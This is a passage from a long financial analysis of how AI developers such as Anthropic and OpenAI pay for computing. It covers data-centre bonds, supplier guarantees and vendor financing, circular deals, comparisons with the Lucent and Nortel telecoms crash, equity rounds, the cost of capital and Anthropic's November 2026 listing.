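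Meridian Arc's lower interest rate is harder to explain this way. Like Lake Mariner, it issued junk-rated five-year bonds for an unfinished site, with Google supporting Fluidstack's obligations, but it paid 6.25%, 1.5 points less than Lake Mariner. Google's support may have been broader, and general demand for such bonds had grown. American junk bonds for AI infrastructure reached $26.6 billion in the first four months of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*.

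Lake Mariner's investors were also buying a kind of bond that Bloomberg called novel at the time. By April they had seen several more. I think some of the 1.5 points may have been a charge for novelty. If so, it faded within six months, before the buildings had much of a payment record and far faster than a company can build a financial record of its own.

Google's support seems to have lowered the rate. Applied Digital, another developer, pays 9.25% on bonds for data centres that it leases to CoreWeave, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*. That is 1.5 points more than the rate on Lake Mariner's bonds, but the gap is only a rough guide to what the support is worth because the developers and leases also differ.

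Anthropic has since begun to sign leases directly with data centre developers, without going through Fluidstack. In July 2026 TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, as Cape Fear Advisors noted. Banks were also arranging a bridge loan of roughly $15 billion for a campus that Nexus Data Centers is leasing to Anthropic, according to Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing*. The developer expects to replace the loan with longer-term borrowing. Unless a company with stronger credit backs these leases, the lenders will have to judge Anthropic's own credit.

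### How OpenAI's partners borrow for it

OpenAI has left most of the borrowing for its data centres to other companies. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" By late 2025 the company's partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion in bonds, bank loans and private credit tied to OpenAI, The American Bazaar reported.

For example, a campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan, is part of Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and Oracle are building together. Blackstone and the developer Related Digital set up a project company, which is borrowing $14 billion to build 974 megawatts of capacity. Oracle leases the whole campus and guarantees the rent. KBRA (2026) rated the debt BBB, and its announcement discusses Oracle's credit without mentioning OpenAI.

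The lease protects lenders better than the one at Lake Mariner. Oracle has to start paying rent on a fixed date, can't cancel over construction delays, and pays all the running costs. These terms let the project company borrow a lot relative to its income, which KBRA expects to average only 1.14 times the debt payments. But KBRA could lower the rating if Oracle's credit weakened.

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating that summer to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Oracle is an established company, and in the year to May 2026 it made an operating profit of more than $20 billion, over 30% of its revenue, according to 鲍's account of Financial Times reporting. But it also had $168 billion of debt, was spending more cash than it brought in, and had another $260 billion of data-centre lease obligations that weren't yet on its balance sheet.

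Oracle's debt was about eight times its yearly operating profit, or about 21 times with the leases included. This measure is harsher than S&P's, because operating profit is lower than EBITDA and part of the lease bill is many years away, but it gives a rough idea of the size of Oracle's obligations.

Oracle's customers had signed contracts for $638 billion of future services, and S&P estimated that about half of this, roughly $319 billion, was from OpenAI. Oracle has to build and run the data centres before OpenAI owes it most of that money, but Oracle will owe rent on many of the buildings whether or not OpenAI pays.

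Investors had worried about this well before the downgrade. In November 2025, Barclays analysts warned that Oracle's rating could fall to BBB-, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist. The next month, the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose above 1.25% of the amount insured, its highest level since 2009.

OpenAI was only partly responsible for the downgrade, since Oracle chose to expand this fast and has other customers. Still, OpenAI's weak credit has probably raised Oracle's borrowing costs. Each extra half a percentage point of interest would cost Oracle about $840 million a year once it had replaced all its existing debt. Oracle's long and profitable record didn't prevent this, because lenders were worried about how much it had borrowed and whether its largest customer could pay.

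### Nvidia's support in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to provide up to $105 billion of credit support for the first phase of an OpenAI site in Pike County, Ohio, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). That is more than Broadcom's two guarantees for Anthropic's chips combined. OpenAI has secured up to about 8 gigawatts of capacity there, and the first 800 megawatts should open by 2028.

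The landlord is SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* that Nvidia's guarantee will help OpenAI secure the lease, and that in return Nvidia will be the only chip supplier at the site.

In July, Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, along with $350 billion of financing for chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion by late August.

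OpenAI may pay for the guarantee through higher chip prices. If it spent $350 billion on chips for the campus, a price 1% higher than a competitor's would cost it an extra $3.5 billion. OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia's chips anyway, but it can no longer use a rival's offer to bargain for a lower price.

Nvidia's support will reportedly end once OpenAI has a satisfactory credit rating. This makes sense for Nvidia, whose support would substitute for a rating that OpenAI doesn't yet have. But it leaves a risk for SB Energy's lenders, because OpenAI could later lose that rating. If Nvidia's promise had lapsed permanently by then, the lenders would have only OpenAI to rely on.

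### Do higher borrowing costs come back as rent?

A landlord that pays more interest might charge its tenant more rent, so an AI developer could pay indirectly for weak credit. Three of Fluidstack's leases allow a rough check of this. The Lake Mariner and River Bend totals come from Cooley and King & Spalding, and the Abernathy total comes from Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*.

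The leases have different lengths, which distorts a simple average because rents rise every year. TeraWulf expects the first two Lake Mariner buildings to bring in $3.7 billion in their first ten years and another $5 billion if Fluidstack stays for ten more. Those figures imply that the rent rises by about 3% a year. Applying the same increase to all three leases gives an estimate of the rent in the first year:

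| Site | Total rent | Length | Average yearly rent per MW | Estimated first-year rent per MW | Landlord's interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | $6.7 billion | 10 years | $1.77 million | $1.55 million | 7.75% |
| Abernathy | $9.5 billion | 25 years | $2.26 million | $1.55 million | 7.25% |
| River Bend | $7.0 billion | 15 years | $1.90 million | $1.54 million | 6.192% |

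The first-year rents are almost identical, although the landlords' interest rates differ by up to 1.6 points. With $9 million of debt per megawatt, a 1.6-point difference comes to about $140,000 per megawatt a year, or 9% of the rent. If landlords added their interest costs to the rent, Lake Mariner should be noticeably more expensive than River Bend.

Fluidstack seems to have paid roughly a market rent, so each landlord's profit depended on its interest rate. This is consistent with the order of events, since a landlord needs a signed lease before it can sell bonds and therefore agrees the rent before it knows its interest rate.

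Three leases with one tenant are weak evidence, though. The 3% increase is an estimate, and the leases divide running costs differently. River Bend also cost much more to build per megawatt, which may have raised its rent and hidden the effect of its cheaper debt. If interest rates rose for every landlord, some would stop building and rents would probably rise for everyone. Anthropic pays Fluidstack rather than the landlords, and Fluidstack could charge it extra for the risk.

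Even if Anthropic paid the full cost, it would be small. One percentage point of interest on all $15.2 billion of debt is $152 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's computing commitments for the twelve months from October 2026. As with the chips, getting the buildings at all was probably worth far more to Anthropic than a lower interest rate.

Part of the cost of weak credit may really disappear when the supporting company can use the building itself. If Fluidstack fails, Google can fill Lake Mariner with its own chips and customers, so it might lose little by taking over the lease. Oracle would find it much harder to replace a customer that accounts for half of its contracted revenue. If OpenAI stopped paying in Ohio, Nvidia would probably have to find another tenant for several gigawatts of capacity, because it doesn't run a large cloud business.

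## Why do suppliers lend to and invest in the AI developers that buy from them?

A guarantee costs Nvidia or Broadcom nothing unless the customer defaults. Suppliers also put their own money into AI developers by lending to them or buying their shares, which is called vendor financing. Ordinary businesses do this on a small scale when they deliver goods and let the customer pay a month later.

Even that month can be expensive. Under a common arrangement, customers get 2% off if they pay within ten days and otherwise owe the full price after thirty. A customer that gives up the discount is in effect borrowing for twenty days at 2%, which works out at about 45% a year. *Trade Credit* (Petersen and Rajan, 1997), another study of small American firms, found that such firms used more of this credit when they couldn't get bank loans, which suggests that suppliers would lend to firms that banks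 wouldn't.

### What a supplier has at stake

Suppose a supplier spends $50 making chips, sells them for $100, and lets the customer pay in a year. If the customer goes bankrupt and repays only half, the supplier gets back the $50 it spent. A bank that had lent the customer $100 to buy the same chips would lose $50.

This lets the supplier charge much less interest than a bank. A bank that expects a 10% chance of default, and a 60% loss if that happens, has to charge 10.6% to break even. The supplier could charge no interest and still collect an average of $94 on a $100 loan, well above its production cost.

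But the supplier loses this advantage if another customer would have paid cash. A supplier that turns down a $100 cash offer to sell on credit gives up $100, and loses $50 in the bankruptcy, as the bank does. Computing was scarce enough in the third quarter of 2026 that Anthropic paid well above its usual prices for short-term capacity, so the profit margin probably explains less of today's vendor financing than it would if computing were plentiful. It may matter more for chips due in 2027 and later, when supply could have caught up with demand.

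Suppliers have other advantages over banks. Petersen and Rajan argue that suppliers learn about a customer from its orders and can resell repossessed goods more easily. A supplier also expects to profit from future sales if the customer survives, which gives it something like a share in the business, as a bank with few competitors has.

Later work adds two more reasons. *In-Kind Finance* (Burkart and Ellingsen, 2004) points out that a borrower can misuse cash more easily than goods. Cuñat (2007) argues that suppliers can collect debts that banks can't because a supplier can threaten to stop deliveries.

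Most trade credit lasts for weeks, and much of the evidence on it comes from small firms. The loans to AI developers could last for years, so these studies explain suppliers' motives better than they predict the terms.

### Notes that pay the chip rent

Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity from Broadcom for five years for a total of $125.2 billion in rent. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that, about a third, in convertible notes, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report of 1 October 2026.

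Under the contract that Rijo describes, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note each quarter instead of paying rent, but it can't draw any of the loan in cash. The arrangement fits Burkart and Ellingsen's argument almost perfectly, because Anthropic can use the loan only for Broadcom's chips.

The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. The interest is added to the debt every quarter rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with a note, it would owe $1.31 billion after three years at 9%, or $1.47 billion at 13%.

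These rates aren't generous, because Broadcom gets 9% while outside investors accepted 8.5% in June on the junior chip debt that Broadcom didn't support. Broadcom also gets the right to turn its notes into Anthropic shares, and lenders normally accept less interest in return for such a right. Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices in the public copy of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how much the right is worth. Broadcom does seem willing to lend more than other investors would, and to wait for its money. At the average rent of about $6.3 billion a quarter, $42 billion would cover nearly seven quarters.

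Google and Amazon have promised money too, although their remaining amounts take some working out:

- Google agreed to provide $30 billion, some of it dependent on Anthropic's revenue. Its purchase of $10 billion of shares in November counts towards that sum, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explains, which leaves $20 billion.
- Amazon promised $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later, according to an entry for 20 April 2026 in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its total investment has since grown from $8 billion to the $18 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so about $15 billion seems to be left.

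With Broadcom's $42 billion, that makes $77 billion, which matches press reports. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic had drawn none of Broadcom's or Google's notes by the end of September, and Amazon held every note outstanding. Anthropic also said that it didn't expect to issue any notes to Broadcom before its November share sale.

The rest of Amazon's money becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the arrangement expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Now that Anthropic has listed, it would issue Amazon ordinary shares rather than notes in return for the money, according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of Amazon's quarterly report.

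Broadcom has protected itself fairly well. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. If Anthropic defaults in certain ways, much of the remaining rent could come due at once. Anthropic might not be able to use the notes to pay it, and so could lose that credit when it most needed it.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom both supplies hardware to the company and helps finance it. KSL reports that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could limit how much computing Anthropic gets. A customer that owes its supplier tens of billions of dollars is also in a weak position to negotiate its next order or take it to a competitor.

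### How a higher share price produced a $94 billion charge

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About nine tenths of the loss came from Amazon's convertible notes and used no cash.

Suppose a company borrows $100 with a note that the lender can exchange for ten shares, at a time when each share is worth $10. If the shares rise to $50, the lender can exchange the note for $500 of shares. A company that records the note at its market value must then report a debt of about $500 and a loss of about $400. When the lender converts, the company issues ten shares and no longer owes the debt, so it never pays the $400 in cash.

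Amazon's notes work the same way on a much larger scale. They have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into about 1.84 billion shares, at $3.37 a share. Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on 30 September and recorded a charge of $94.3 billion for the increase since January. Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day. Cape Fear Advisors couldn't explain a gap that large, though both companies were estimating the price of shares that weren't yet trading.

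At November's offer price of $83, each share was worth almost 25 times what Amazon had paid for it. That is a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, who own less of the company as a result. But Amazon took the risk when Anthropic was worth far less, and Anthropic would have given up about as many shares if it had sold them to Amazon outright at $3.37. Lenders can mostly ignore the charge because they care about cash. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice.

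A cap on Amazon's ownership allowed it to convert only about 293 million shares' worth of notes at the November sale. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares will convert at the end of each quarter as the cap allows, or Anthropic will repay them in cash when they come due. Until then, every $1 rise in Anthropic's share price will continue to lower its reported profit by roughly $1.5 billion, and every $1 fall will raise it by the same amount. If the shares fell from $83 to $73, Anthropic would report a gain of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its revenue for the third quarter.

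### Share purchases and warrants

Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale in November, at the same price of $83 a share. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors. AMD's purchase partly fulfills a promise in its July supply contract to invest up to $5 billion.

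The suppliers bought Class N shares, which have no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says holders of this class are mainly "strategic business partners". Any power these companies have over Anthropic therefore comes from their contracts and their ability to sell chips to someone else.

The best-known investment in OpenAI by a supplier turned out much smaller than announced. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI would fill its data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. The companies had signed only a letter of intent, and when OpenAI raised money in February 2026, Nvidia's part was $30 billion.

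Under their agreement of October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. It has paid OpenAI no cash. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it buys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last batch requires a share price of $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to pay for chips.

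This is effectively a discount, and American accounting rules treat it as one. AMD has to subtract the warrants' estimated value at the time of the grant from the revenue it reports on the sales. Nvidia doesn't normally have to subtract anything when it pays a fair price for a customer's shares and the customer then buys its chips, even though money goes from Nvidia to the customer and back.

### The case against circular financing

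*The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)* (Zitron, September 2026) describes how Nvidia's money returns to Nvidia. Nvidia funds OpenAI, which rents Nvidia's chips from Microsoft, Google, Amazon or CoreWeave. Those companies spend the rent on servers, and the server makers buy the chips from Nvidia.

Suppose a supplier invests $100 in a customer, and the customer spends it all on chips that cost the supplier $50 to make. The supplier reports $100 of revenue and $50 of profit, though the only money it received was its own. If stock-market investors expect the order to repeat every year and value the supplier at 20 times its yearly profit, its market value rises by $1,000, and the supplier can then afford to invest in more customers.

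The investment may also raise the customer's valuation, because the customer has more chips and a famous shareholder. The supplier can then report a gain on its stake. Amazon raised the recorded value of its investments in private companies by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of its investment in Anthropic.

Everyone in this example may be honest, and the shares could easily be worth $100, but the supplier's accounts no longer show how many chips the customer would have bought with its own money. This matters to the supplier as well as to its investors, because a supplier can use orders to judge a customer's health only if the customer had to find the money elsewhere. Vendor financing therefore undermines one of the advantages that made it attractive.

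Competition can make this worse. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet so heavily that Broadcom had to follow. If every chip company offers financing to avoid losing orders, each may lend more than it thinks wise.

### How much of the buying do suppliers fund?

The $77 billion of remaining facilities and the $26 billion of share purchases total $103 billion, about 11% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments. Including Broadcom's guarantees to outside lenders, at their maximum of $72.5 billion, raises the share to just under 20%, so Anthropic will have to find most of the money elsewhere.

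The picture is less reassuring for individual suppliers:

| Supplier | Money provided or promised | Anthropic's commitments to it | Supplier's money as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | $43 billion | $125.2 billion | 34% |
| Amazon | $33 billion | at least $110 billion | 30% |
| Google | $30 billion | at least $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Microsoft | up to $6 billion | at least $47.2 billion | up to 13% |

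These fractions are approximate because Amazon's total includes money that Anthropic has probably already spent, and Google's leaves out whatever it paid for its older shares. Only the money from Broadcom's notes has to go back to the company that provided it. Still, a quarter or a third is a large fraction, and a critic could fairly say that Anthropic's orders from these companies are larger than it could afford alone.

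Whether circular sales distort a supplier's total sales depends on how much else it sells. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, 4% of Alphabet's (Google's parent company) and 1.5% of Amazon's. If we multiply these figures by the shares in the table, supplier money would account for about 13% of Broadcom's revenue, 1% of Alphabet's and less than 0.5% of Amazon's. Broadcom's percentage will fall if its other sales grow as fast as it expects. Circular sales to Anthropic are too small to mislead anyone about Amazon or Alphabet as a whole.

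Nvidia is harder to judge because it invests in so many of its customers. Its stakes in them rose from about $7 billion to $99 billion in the year to July 2026 (Francis, 2026, *Is there an AI bubble?*). Its sales that year were roughly $300 billion. Even if the entire increase had been new cash that customers spent on Nvidia's chips, it would have paid for about 30% of those sales. The true share must be lower, since part of the increase came from rising share prices and some customers spent the money on other things.

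Critics who add up announced deals get much larger totals, but Nvidia's deals with OpenAI were much smaller when signed than when announced.

### Do end users pay for the chips?

Suppliers and developers can't keep funding each other without money from outside, so whether the arrangement lasts depends largely on how much developers earn from ordinary customers. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, including $303 million from Microsoft and $867 million from SoftBank, both of them investors. The remaining $11.9 billion covered only 35% of its $34 billion of costs, about half of which were payments to Microsoft. Some costs, such as pay in shares, used no cash, but investors were clearly paying for much of OpenAI's computing.

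Anthropic does far better, with revenue that covered about 97% of its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. Lower prices and discounts reduced that revenue by about $600 million, but it still grew because customers were using more of the product, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came through cloud providers' online marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Most of the buyers are presumably other businesses paying through their cloud accounts, so most of this revenue is probably not circular, even though Amazon, Google and Microsoft both run the marketplaces and supply Anthropic. A stronger concern is that some of Anthropic's customers are young software companies spending their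 own investors' money, and they might cut back quickly if it ran out.

The charge of circularity is therefore stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, at least for computing they have already used. It is stronger for Anthropic's future orders, because the company's yearly commitments from late 2027 to 2030 are far larger than its current revenue. Suppliers planning factories around those orders are relying on end users Anthropic doesn't yet have.

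### Lucent and Nortel

People who worry about vendor financing usually bring up the telecoms crash. Lucent and Nortel made equipment for telephone and internet networks, and in the late 1990s they lent heavily to new phone companies that had little money to build networks. By Tunguz's count, Lucent had committed $8.1 billion to customer financing by 2000 and Nortel $3.1 billion. Lucent's total was about 28% of its annual sales, excluding the divisions it was about to spin off.

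One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses. In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. Later, near the end of financial quarters, Lucent pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need, so that Lucent could report higher sales. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

A court then ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid it in December 2000, so that Winstar's other creditors could share the money. An appeals court upheld the order in 2009, finding that Lucent had enough control over Winstar to count as an insider. A supplier that uses its loans to direct a customer's purchases may therefore end up worse off than an ordinary lender.

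Bad loans did far less damage to Lucent and Nortel than the collapse in orders. Lucent's yearly sales fell from $28.9 billion to $12.3 billion in two years, and Nortel's fell from about $30 billion to less than $11 billion. Lucent set aside about $2.2 billion for loans and unpaid bills in its 2001 financial year, when it lost $16.2 billion in total. Nortel lost $27.3 billion in 2001, mostly by writing down companies it had bought at the top of the market. If all $3.1 billion of Nortel's customer financing had gone bad, it would have accounted for only about a ninth of that loss.

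Vendor financing makes a customer's collapse worse for the supplier, which loses both the loan and the customer. Nvidia and Broadcom face this risk too. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because customers are using what the AI suppliers sell. After the telecoms crash, only a few per cent of the optical fibre in the ground carried traffic. In 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for computing because it couldn't get enough. This could change, and phone companies in 1999 also thought demand would fill their networks.

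Today's suppliers are also much stronger financially than Lucent, which the rating agencies cut to junk in 2001. Broadcom, for example, produces enough cash to absorb a large loss. And much of Nvidia's money has gone into shares, which can't push a customer into default. If OpenAI's value fell by half, Nvidia's stake would lose about half its value, but OpenAI wouldn't owe Nvidia anything.

Broadcom looks more like Lucent because it relies on notes and guarantees. These could total as much as $114.5 billion, about equal to the $115 billion of AI chip revenue that Broadcom expects in its 2027 financial year, while Lucent's commitments were a little over a quarter of its yearly sales. Broadcom would lose the full amount only if Anthropic defaulted after using all its notes and the racks were nearly worthless, which is unlikely. But losing even a quarter of it, about $29 billion, would also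 mean losing the company that Broadcom expects to be its largest computing customer in 2027.

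## Why have AI developers relied on huge share sales, and what does that money cost?

Supplier financing covers less than half of what AI developers have promised to spend. Most of the cash they hold came from selling shares to investment funds, suppliers and, since November 2026, the public. In May 2026 investors bought $65 billion of new Anthropic shares. A month later, investors lent only $4.5 billion against Anthropic's chips without Broadcom's support.

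### Why shares suit an AI developer

Suppose Anthropic had borrowed $30 billion for five years in February 2026 at 8.5%, the rate on that unsupported chip debt. It would owe about $2.6 billion of interest a year, and then the $30 billion itself in early 2031, just after the years when its computing bills are largest. The interest would have used about a third of Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spends more cash than it brings in, so it would have had to pay the interest on a similar loan with money from other investors.

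A company doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling shares, and Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends either, according to Mowshowitz. Its shareholders can profit only if their shares rise in value.

Uncertainty about growth also puts off shareholders much less than lenders. Suppose a company worth $100 is equally likely to stay the same size for five years or to grow by 40% a year. It would end up worth $100 or $538, an average of $319. A $100 company certain to grow by 20% a year would end up worth $249. Both have the same average growth rate, but the uncertain one is worth 28% more on average.

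In *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003), Pástor and Veronesi built a model of share prices on this effect. They found that young American companies have higher share prices relative to their recorded assets, and that this ratio falls as companies age and investors learn how profitable they are. A short record can therefore raise a company's share price while making its loans more expensive. The uncertainty still has a drawback for shareholders, because young companies' shares have more volatile returns.

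### The main rounds

The valuation announced for a private share sale, or round, usually includes the money raised in it. An investor who pays $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion gets 30/380, or 7.9%, of a company that was valued at $350 billion before the sale.

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Yearly revenue rate | Valuation ÷ revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | $10 billion (June 2025) | 30 |
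| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | $23 billion | 37 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Autumn 2026, unfinished | OpenAI | up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

The revenue rates are mostly the companies' own run-rate figures. The March 2026 rate is OpenAI's first-quarter revenue times four. Fortune (2026) reported the $47 billion rate for May, which is consistent with Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion.

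Anthropic's May valuation, excluding the new money, was 2.4 times its February valuation, while its run-rate revenue had grown to 3.4 times its February level. Investors paid about a quarter less for each dollar of revenue than in February, so revenue growth explains the higher valuation better than investors' rising enthusiasm does.

Investors were paying more than 20 times revenue for a company that had only just begun to make an operating profit. A lender looking at the same accounts would mostly want to know how much cash the company had left after paying its bills, and for how many years it had run a surplus. Very fast growth can make the accounts less reassuring to a lender, because most of the evidence is only months old.

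### Money promised and money received

Investors paid OpenAI only $10 billion of the $40 billion at first. SoftBank, which had promised most of the money, could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured as a more ordinary profit-making company by the end of 2025. OpenAI met the deadline, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion in December.

The $122 billion round of March 2026 also consisted of investor commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). OpenAI held about $73 billion at the end of that month and had burned $3.7 billion in the quarter, so it could have received at most about $77 billion by then. Investors therefore had yet to pay at least about $45 billion. Amazon alone had promised $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on OpenAI meeting certain conditions.

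If OpenAI kept burning $40 billion a year, the other $45 billion from investors would make its money last until late 2028 instead of the autumn of 2027. But investors have promised that $45 billion only conditionally, so a lender shouldn't count it as cash.

Anthropic has received a larger part of its private money. The main amounts it has yet to receive are Google's and Amazon's remaining commitments. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets for Google's money in the public contracts.

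Staged payments protect investors, who can keep the rest of their money if the company misses its targets. But the company then loses that funding when it is likely to need it most.

### What private investors get besides ordinary shares

Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which can carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back after lenders are repaid but before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

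Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 10% of the shares in a company with no debt, and a rival later buys the company for $40 million. Ordinary shares would give the investor $4 million. A liquidation preference lets it take back its $10 million first, leaving the other shareholders $30 million to divide instead of $36 million. If the rival pays $300 million, the investor does better to give up the preference and take 10%, or $30 million.

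Investors may also get protection against later sales at a lower price. Say the same company runs short of money and sells 2 million new shares at $5. Under the harshest version, a full ratchet, the company treats the investor as if it had paid $5 too, so its 1 million shares become 2 million. The more usual version adjusts the price according to how large the cheap sale is:

new price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

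A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number the company actually sold. In this example, the formula gives $10 × (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or $9.17, and the investor gets about 1.09 million shares. In both versions, the other shareholders, including employees, bear the cost.

These rights make announced valuations hard to interpret, because those valuations are calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest preferred share. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Gornall and Strebulaev valued each class of share separately for 135 private American companies with announced valuations above $1 billion. The announced figures were 48% too high on average. Some investors had priority over all other shareholders, and about 15% of the companies had guaranteed their newest investors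 a certain return in a public listing.

An AI developer with many willing investors probably has to grant fewer of these rights than a struggling start-up. But if it does grant them, the headline price doesn't include all of its cost of capital.

### What the February round cost in hindsight

The investors who paid $30 billion for Anthropic shares in February 2026 owned 7.9% of the company. In May, new investors valued it at $900 billion, not counting the money they were putting in. At that valuation, the February investors' stake was worth about $71 billion, ignoring any shares issued in between.

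Existing shareholders had therefore given up $71 billion of value for $30 billion of cash. The $41 billion difference would have paid the interest on a $30 billion loan at 8.5% for 16 years. If Anthropic had waited until May, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 3.2% of the company.

But nobody knew in February that the price would more than double. If investors had been sure of it, they would have paid far more for the shares. Suppose they had seen a one-in-three chance of this rise and a two-in-three chance of losing 60% of their money. Their average return would have been about 5.6% over the 15 weeks between the rounds, or roughly 20% a year. Their actual return was huge because the gamble succeeded, so it is a poor guide to the return they had required.

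The comparison also assumes that Anthropic would have grown as fast without the money. Anthropic might have had to order less computing power, and its original owners might now own a larger share of a smaller company. There is also no evidence that investors would have lent Anthropic $30 billion at 8.5% without chips as security.

### What investors probably required beforehand

No contract records the return that shareholders wanted in February, so it has to be estimated from studies of similar investments.

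One way to estimate the return shareholders require is to start with the interest rate on government bonds and add a premium for risk that investors can't avoid by owning many companies. *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2005) found that when the stock market rises or falls, the value of young private companies moves almost twice as much. If government bonds pay 4.5% and investors expect the stock market to earn 5 points more than that, the premium for these companies would be about 10 points, and their shareholders would require a return of about 14.5%.

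Venture capitalists, whose funds invest in young private companies, say they want much more. Those surveyed for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) required an average return of 31% a year. They may set that target high partly because founders' forecasts tend to be optimistic.

| Estimate | Yearly return | Yearly cost on $30 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
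| Junior chip debt, for comparison | 8.5% | $2.6 billion |
| Market-risk method | about 15% | $4.5 billion |
| Rough middle estimate | about 20% | $6 billion |
| Venture capitalists' stated target | 31% | $9.3 billion |

Past returns don't narrow this range much. Cochrane estimated an average return of 59% a year for investments made between 1987 and 2000, after correcting for data that mostly covered companies that had done well enough to sell shares again. The uncorrected figure was 698%. A few enormous successes raised even the corrected average, and the typical investment did far worse. *Private Equity Performance* (Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, 2014) found that American venture capital funds beat the stock market in the 1990s and then fell behind it in the 2000s.

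Unlike a typical start-up, a company worth $380 billion has thousands of customers and can raise more money quickly, which suggests a figure nearer 15% than 31%. But an investor putting billions into one company can't spread the risk as a fund with 50 small investments can. About 20% seems a reasonable guess, though the true figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

At 20%, equity costs more than twice as much as the junior chip debt. Anthropic doesn't pay the difference in cash and can't default on it. Existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller share of the company's future value. They include employees, so a developer that sells shares too cheaply may also find it harder to pay staff in shares.

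### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. It had suggested a range of $70 to $78, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The price valued the company at about $1.49 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue, such as those for Amazon's notes and employees' options. The outstanding shares alone came to $1.10 trillion.

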